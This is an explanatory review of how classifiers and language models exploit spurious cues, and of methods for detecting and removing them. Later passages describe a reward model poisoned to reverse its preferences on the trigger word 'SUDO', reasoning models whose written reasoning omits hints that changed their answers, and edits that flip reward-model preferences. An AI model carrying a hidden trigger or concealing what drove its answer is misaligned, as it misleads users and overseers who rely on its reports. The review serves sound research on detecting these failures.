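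A model can answer questions about an image without seeing it by using patterns in the benchmark or what it already knows. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a model on the text of part of a test set and testing it on the rest, always without images. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions are built from templates, but helped little on MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so it probably relied on subject knowledge or memory of the questions.

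Some cues arise by accident from how a benchmark is built. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question about an image. In one subset, the question text alone separated the answerable and unanswerable questions perfectly, because of how the designers had made the unanswerable ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. On another task, three models scored zero both with and without images, so an unchanged score is a sign of a shortcut only when the score is good.

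### Cases where the cue gives the wrong answer

A hypothesis-only test can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as the number of words they share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models use three rules of this kind. Each one says that a premise entails any hypothesis of a certain form, and each is easy to break:

- The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
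- The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

MultiNLI contains few examples that would teach a model not to use these rules. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the shared-words rule and 261 that contradict it, so 11% of these pairs are exceptions. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut. Without those 133 pairs, fewer than 6% are exceptions.

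McCoy and colleagues wrote templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 new pairs. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, an early pretrained language model. All four were almost always right when the rules were right, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules were wrong. This split shows that the models were following something very like the rules. Their overall score of around 50% would not have shown this, because guessing would give the same score.

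BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the relevant information and didn't use it, like the networks that could recognise a waterbird but relied on the forest behind it.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, made most of the models very accurate on HANS. To test whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail their hypotheses. The added data still included passive sentences that don't, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

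HANS requires someone to guess the rules in advance. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that needs no such guess. Experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually changing the right answer. For example, a sentence correctly says that two dogs of similar colour are face to face in one of a pair of photographs, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. The edit leaves most of the example unchanged, so any cue elsewhere in it still points to the old answer.

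Models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on contrast sets made for ten datasets than on the original tests. Each contrast set consists of a test example and edited versions of it, and consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On a task using photographs, a model scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited examples, but its consistency was 30.1%. With about two edits per set, independent errors would give a consistency of about 29% (0.764 × 0.611²), so getting the original right was almost no sign that the model would also get the edited versions right.

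Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't show that it has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit. A failure also doesn't identify the cue that caused it.

### Finding a cue and testing whether a model uses it

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for cues and added a test of whether a classifier uses each one. It applied this method to MultiNLI.

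1. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. One rule, for instance, is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. A program applies the rules to 5,000 labelled examples and looks for associations with a label. Each association must pass a statistical test that allows for the number of rules, and must pass again on a held-back 30% of the examples. The ten best rules go forward.
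3. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that a rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. The rule's code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the method concludes that the classifier uses the cue.
4. The confirmed rules sort the training data into groups for retraining, such as contradictions with and without a negation word.

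The second step uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly negation words are associated with contradiction. When a hypothesis contains a negation word, the pair is a contradiction 53% of the time, or odds of 1.13 to 1. When it doesn't, the share is about 28%, or odds of 0.39 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86.

Ravuru and Srivastava introduce their method with this figure, which they give for the word "never", and note that it doesn't show whether BERT relies on the word. In their results, they give the same figure for the whole list of negation words. BERT does rely on that list, since removing the words lowered the probability it assigned to "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. RoBERTa, a later model with stronger pretraining, also relied on them.

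The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. The odds ratio did not reliably predict which rules the models used. Negation had the lowest ratio of the ten, and both models used it. The rule with the highest ratio, 10.01, matches words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, and the edits did not confirm that either model used it. The models may still use it, because the test had only 27 examples and the average fall of 7.4 points was close to the one for negation.

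Better evidence comes from a rule that looks for a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. The rule has an odds ratio of 5.39. The same edits to 78 examples lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 6.8 points but barely changed RoBERTa's. Both models had been fine-tuned on the same data, which contained the correlation, but only BERT had learned to use it.

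One published edit satisfies the rule by removing every word on the list, but the sentence still contains a negation. The original hypothesis uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal can take the pagoda form. GPT-4o's version says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". A classifier that responds to negation in general would hardly change its answer, so the test may underestimate how much the classifier relies on negation. The edit also removed three other cues, which could make the effect of any one of them look too large.

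On two collections of film reviews, the second step found strong associations, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 rules that had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because a sentiment classifier should use words such as "superb". The result doesn't show that the classifier ignores these words. An edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so the classifier still has good evidence for the same answer.

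The edits confirmed all ten rules for both models on a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Several rules detect mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are plausible shortcuts. Another detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing these insults lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points. The edits can show that a classifier uses a feature, but someone still has to decide whether that feature is a shortcut.

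For the comments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules to form groups and retrained the last layer of BERT. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled groups. This kind of retraining didn't help BERT on language inference. Another method, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the cues, raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS with ordinary training, so a better pretrained model helped more than removing the cues.

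### Altered mathematics problems

Researchers who can't retrain a large language model can still test it by changing the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would be no harder.

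Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on a set of problems and on new versions with different names or numbers. Of these models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

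Newer models do much better on these problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting information. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the versions with new names and numbers. It failed only the altered problem in 18 pairs and only the original in 5. Since all the pairs come from 100 templates, a few awkward templates could account for the difference.

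The strong conclusion of 2024 has therefore not held up for school mathematics. Changing a name or number now has very little effect, though part of the improvement may come from training on altered problems, which have been public since then.

The evidence is less clear for harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of olympiad-level problems on which frontier models lose accuracy after rewording, renaming or the addition of irrelevant details. The examples show that such failures still occur, but not how common they are. For *INDUCTION* (2026), researchers replaced the symbols in 30 logic tasks with invented words. Gemini 3's correct answers fell from 12 to 10, while GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 22. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

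### Memorised questions and shortcuts

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Contamination inflates scores, as a shortcut does, but researchers can detect it with fresh questions of the same kind, because a model that has memorised the answers will do worse on them. A shortcut will still work on those questions and fail only when the cue changes.

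GSM-Symbolic tests models on school math problems with changed numbers and on problems with an added irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the lower scores on versions with different numbers are a sign of contamination, since each version is a new question. The models could also simply be sensitive to particular numbers. The irrelevant clause tests whether models rely on using every number in the problem, a shortcut that usually works because ordinary school problems contain little information that the solution doesn't need. Comparing problems that have new numbers and an extra clause with problems that have only new numbers would isolate this shortcut.

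Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training, is very unlikely to explain this because the base model was a year older than the dataset. The model must have learned patterns in the wording that carry over to new questions.

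Like a high hypothesis-only score, this finding is about the questions and doesn't show that the image models use the same patterns. Asadi and colleagues also found that mentioning a dataset's name raised models' scores when the images were missing. This could mean that the models remembered some of the questions, or only that they knew the dataset's usual style.

### When an edit changes the task

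A lower score after an edit counts against a model only if the edited question is fair. Suppose a shop has 40 oranges and sells 15, and the model must work out how many are left to sell. If someone adds that 10 of the oranges were bruised, the intended answer may still be 25. But a person could reasonably subtract the bruised ones, assuming that the shop wouldn't sell them.

Giving people the same questions is one way to check whether models fail only because a test is difficult. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, while people from the same population had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models scored close to 100% when the right answer was entailment and close to zero when it wasn't, since the crowd workers did about equally well in both cases (75% and 77%).

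Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their contrast sets, and nobody answered questions they had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 points, on film reviews, and 6.8 points, on a reading test called Quoref. The model's score fell by 9.6 points on film reviews and 15.1 on Quoref. Harder questions might therefore explain almost half of the model's fall on Quoref, but they explain almost none of its fall on film reviews.

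Programs can check some edits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests systems that translate written proofs into a language a computer can verify. An automated check of 2,976 reworded inputs found that 96.4% kept every number and symbol, and the rest differed only in formatting. The researchers also read 100 pairs and found no change in meaning. Automated checks like this suit mathematics because much of its meaning is in the symbols.

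Ordinary sentences are harder to check, and a few edits that change the correct label can distort the result. A reviewer examined 50 of the language inference edits in *UNMASK* and judged that 45 had kept the correct label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the label, and a classifier correctly lowers its probability by 80 points each time, the average falls by 8 points, which is as large as the measured effect of negation.

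RoBERTa's results are evidence against this explanation for some of the rules. RoBERTa is the more accurate classifier, so it should have detected changed labels at least as well as BERT, yet some of the edits that changed BERT's predictions had little effect on RoBERTa's. Both models responded to the edits for negation and shared words, so the comparison doesn't help with those rules. A control edit that rewords the example but keeps the cue would show how much of the fall comes from rewriting alone.

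## Looking inside the model for the cue it uses

Editing an input tests a cue that someone already suspects. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also trace which parts of an input, or which internal features, produced a prediction, without choosing a cue in advance.

### Relevance maps

An attribution method divides a prediction among the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and shows the shares as a heatmap. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score a network gives to a class and works backwards one layer at a time. It divides the relevance R_j of each neuron j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

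R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 3, with 2 coming from one neuron and 1 from another. The first neuron gets 90% of its input from a corner of the picture and the rest from the horse's head, and the second gets all of its input from the head. The corner then receives 1.8 and the head 1.2, which add up to the original score. Gradient-based maps instead show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

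Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used relevance maps to compare a deep network with an older type of classifier that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

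The researchers then checked this by editing images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but barely affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search. Their program computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. It does this using the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the maps, where a large jump between successive eigenvalues is a sign of well-separated groups. A person then looks at only a few groups. The older classifier's maps for horse pictures fell into four groups: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures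 and one for wide ones.

The program also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane pictures mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network used the resulting padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The cue came from how the researchers had prepared the data, so better photographs would not have removed it.

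### Faults in shared models

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developers train their own classifiers on those numbers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found shortcuts in several such models. To explain why a model represents two images as similar, they extended relevance propagation to divide the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image.

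One of the models, PubMedCLIP, had learned from radiology images and their captions. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. However, the test images came from two sources, one of which had no COVID-19 cases. On images from the other source, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images, though there were only 25 of them. The maps showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had lettering.

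CLIP, a general model that learns to match images with captions, also relied on lettering. Adding a logo to every picture lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. The logo barely affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered crops of the same picture, but their maps highlighted people in pictures of fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only fish pictures that included people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

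They attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. Text in a picture helps to match it with its caption, and a person in the middle of a picture is often enough to match two crops of it. But CLIP was also trained on different data, captioned pictures from the internet, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

Every classifier built on such a model inherits the fault, because the model's representation is its only input. If the representation records lettering strongly and the shape of a truck weakly, lettering is the easier cue in any task where the two occur together. Developers could correct their own classifiers, but they would each have to find the fault and repeat the work for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues instead corrected CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. The truck classifier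 then scored 85.0% even with the logo.

The researchers found another unexpected cue in a detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each product's picture with pictures of good products. The maps showed that the detector responded partly to fine grain in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the grain disappeared and all the anomaly scores fell. The share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture first largely solved the problem.

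### Explanations for people who don't know the cue

A tag is easy to see in a heatmap once someone has pointed it out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

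To check that a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. They then tested four attribution methods, a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user.

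The researchers compared heatmaps using a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When faulty models were given hand X-rays with the tag, their heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The methods can therefore confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects. But they did not reveal the tag from images without it, since a heatmap can only highlight what is in the image. The attribution methods and TCAV also performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

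The maps also often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag when sound models received images with it, even though those models didn't rely on it. With the simplest gradient method and the dog photographs, the sound model's maps were slightly closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than the faulty model's were (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

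| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heatmaps and TCAV made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but without a warning, their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model.

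Lapuschkin and colleagues did discover the horse tag and the aeroplane padding, but they examined whole classes of pictures in which the cue was common, and confirmed their suspicions by changing the pictures. A person who looks at a few heatmaps has neither advantage. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, but its evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without the cue, which a developer who has only the faulty model can't do.

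### Switching off features

Heatmaps show which part of an image a model relied on, but not which feature of that part it used. If a map highlights a face, the model could be using gender, age or expression. Examining individual neurons rarely reveals which, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into more readable features. It approximates a list of activations x as

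x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) v_i,

where b is a constant, v_i is the direction that represents feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than numbers in x, but training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Group DRO would not help because there were no exceptions to this pattern. The classifier was based on a language model with 70 million parameters. The procedure had four steps.

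1. They estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features with large enough effects.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature most, looked at which words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to occupation. Some of these promoted words associated with women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. They trained the classifier further on the same data, with the features still switched off.

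They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
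| Then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The procedure almost matched training on balanced data without using any labelled exceptions. It depended on the autoencoders because the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%.

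Marks and colleagues say that their method doesn't require knowing the cue in advance, but they judged the features themselves and knew that the cue was gender. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well someone who didn't know the cue would do. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and inspecting the features would miss any cue in that remainder.

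### Correcting models without retraining

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies sparse autoencoders to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and which developers then use to train language models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes several ways to make a reward model prefer the worse of two answers. One is to paraphrase both answers. Another is to add a sentence to the better answer warning that it may be harmful, and one to the worse answer saying that it is helpful and safe. (The warning is not a neutral edit, since a reader might reasonably mark an answer down for it.)

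On a dataset about harmlessness, a classifier trained on sparse features distinguished original pairs from paraphrased pairs that had reversed the preference with 92% to 95% accuracy. One trained on raw activations scored 51% to 56%. Correcting the preferences was harder. In a reward model with 8 billion parameters, suppressing the features that paraphrasing had made too active restored 29.5% of the reversed preferences. But it also made the model wrong on 14.2% of the original pairs and lowered its score on a broader benchmark from 87.0% to 81.4%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the benchmark score fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. Some of the suppressed features were evidently useful for other tasks.

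A learned correction to the reward score did less damage. In the larger model, it left the benchmark score almost unchanged and restored 81.3% of the preferences that added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that paraphrasing had reversed.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, corrected a language model that predicts from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient has a given disease. Changing only the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. Their method applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, instead of using sparse autoencoders, to see which answer each layer favours.

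If an early layer and the last layer favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough between them, the method strengthens that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Across 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, and for hypertension it fell to 38.0%, so most of the dependence on gender remained. The method also never identifies a cue, so a developer using it would not learn that gender was a problem.

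### Asking the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the cue they use, according to earlier evidence reviewed in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to worked examples. The cues changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

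In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without such training.

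Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases on average, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. This rate was not clearly higher for larger models.

Disclosure rates also varied by type of hint. Models disclosed a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before in 35.5%. The last figure may be too low because some switches could be accidental. When Young only reordered the options, 186 of 5,976 answers moved to the target. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "previous answer" hint were also accidental, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate for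 the rest would be about 50%.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging criteria were different. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can change how models rank. A procedure that began by searching for key phrases ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it seventh. The phrase search counts any mention of a hint, even if the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

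By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%, so users who see only the final answer learn much less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose an option, so the hint may be missing simply because the answers were brief.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete without being false. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the written reasoning samples omitted the hint that had changed the answer. Yet replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer again, so the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

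They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 90%. This is compatible with a low rate per explanation, since 16 explanations that each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint would give about the same result. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a hidden answer key or a pattern of black squares.

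Their objection is a good one if the question is whether written reasoning affects the answer. It is less helpful to a developer looking for a shortcut, who needs the text to name the cue. Repeated sampling is an easy way to find some cues, but an explanation that never mentions a cue is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

### When inspection and behaviour disagree

Inspecting a model can suggest cues that nobody would otherwise have tested, such as the padding around aeroplane pictures, but the model may not behave as the inspection suggests. Kauffmann and colleagues' maps of fish pictures suggested that CLIP responded to people and not to fish. Yet a classifier built on CLIP identified 16 kinds of fish with 83.8% accuracy when every picture included a person, compared with 86.5% on the original pictures. A person's presence alone can't distinguish the species in those pictures,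 so CLIP's representation probably contains a good deal of information about fish. The maps explain the similarity between two images, which depends most on the strongest features, while a classifier can give extra weight to weaker ones.

If a heatmap highlights a tag but adding or removing the tag doesn't affect the prediction, the model's behaviour is the better guide. A behavioural test that finds nothing is less conclusive. One of the reward models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* was trained on poisoned data that made it reverse its preferences when the prompt contained the word "SUDO". Tests without that word would not reveal the problem. Suppressing the features that the word activated restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences on the harmlessness dataset. However, the researchers had to know the trigger already, because they found those features by comparing inputs with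 and without it.

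## Word statistics as a source of both ability and social bias

Most of the cues in the earlier examples, such as a source tag on horse photographs, came from accidents of data collection that more careful collectors could have removed. Language is harder to clean up because models learn what words mean from the same statistics that reflect how people write about men, women and ethnic groups.

### Meaning from neighbouring words

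A word vector, or embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe a method called skip-gram, in which a simple network learns these numbers by trying to predict which words appear near each other. Each word j has an input vector v_j and an output vector u_j. The model's probability of finding word i near word j is

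P(i | j) = exp(u_i · v_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_j),

where k runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbours in real text more probable. "School" and "university" have similar neighbours, so they end up with similar vectors.

Word vectors also reflect relations between words. Cristianini, in *AI Bias from the Wild*, gives the example of encyclopedia entries that call Paris the capital and most populous city of France, and Madrid that of Spain. These parallel contexts make the difference between the vectors for Paris and France similar to the difference between those for Madrid and Spain.

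A program can then solve analogies by arithmetic. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", it computes biggest − big + small and looks for the nearest word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports 65.6% accuracy on 19,544 such questions about grammar, geography and family relations, although nobody had given the model rules for any of them. Wrong answers are often close to the right one. In Cristianini's demonstration, Madrid − Spain + Germany gives Munich and Stuttgart before Berlin.

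Word statistics can also be used for translation. Mikolov and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors separately and noticed that words for the same things formed similar patterns in both. They used the 5,000 most common English words and their Spanish translations to fit a matrix W that minimises Σ‖Wx_i − z_i‖², where x_i is the English vector and z_i the Spanish one. To translate a new word x, they looked for the Spanish word closest to Wx. The first guess was right for 53% of the next thousand words, and the right answer was among the top five for 75%, with synonyms counted as mistakes.

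The same training links "nurse" to "she" if people often write them together. Cristianini asks how an algorithm that learns the meaning of "nurse" or "pilot" from everyday use could avoid also learning how people perceive those jobs. The prediction task does not discourage this, because associating "nurse" with either "hospital" or "she" helps predict which words appear near it.

The most famous example of this bias is misleading, though. Many articles quote the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", but the standard software can't return any of the words in the question, so "doctor" was never a possible answer. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to a similar query about computer programmers changed from "homemaker"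 to "computer programmer".

The restriction also makes the vectors look more capable than they are. Without it, accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74% to 21%, often because the nearest word was one of the input words, as when king − man + woman gives "king". Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain social biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

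### The word-association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used a better method. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". Their version replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, the association is

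s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

To compare two sets of target words, X and Y, they compute an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose "programmer" has a similarity of 0.40 to "man" and 0.25 to "woman", so its association with "man" is 0.15. If "nurse" has similarities of 0.20 and 0.45, its association is −0.25. Dividing the difference between the two associations, 0.40, by their standard deviation, 0.20, gives a d of 2. That is the largest possible value, but any difference gives 2 or −2 when each side has only one target word. The real tests therefore use between 6 and 32 words in each target set, and also measure how often a random regrouping of the words gives a larger difference.

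Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The table compares some of the results with those of the original psychological studies.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect in people | Effect in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
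| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one measures variation in people's reaction times and the other measures variation between words. Still, every association tested pointed in the same direction as it does in people.

The effect sizes depend on the training text. With vectors trained on Google News, the effect for European American and African American names was only 0.58, and a preference for young people's names over old people's disappeared. Many names are rare in that smaller collection, which makes their vectors less reliable. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports the same racial difference with larger sets of attribute words, but no clear difference in emotional tone between male and female names.

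Caliskan and colleagues also measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female terms, and compared this with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so a linear fit would explain 81% of the variation. Vectors learned only from text therefore contained a good deal of information about which jobs women and men do. For first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

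### Accuracy and fairness

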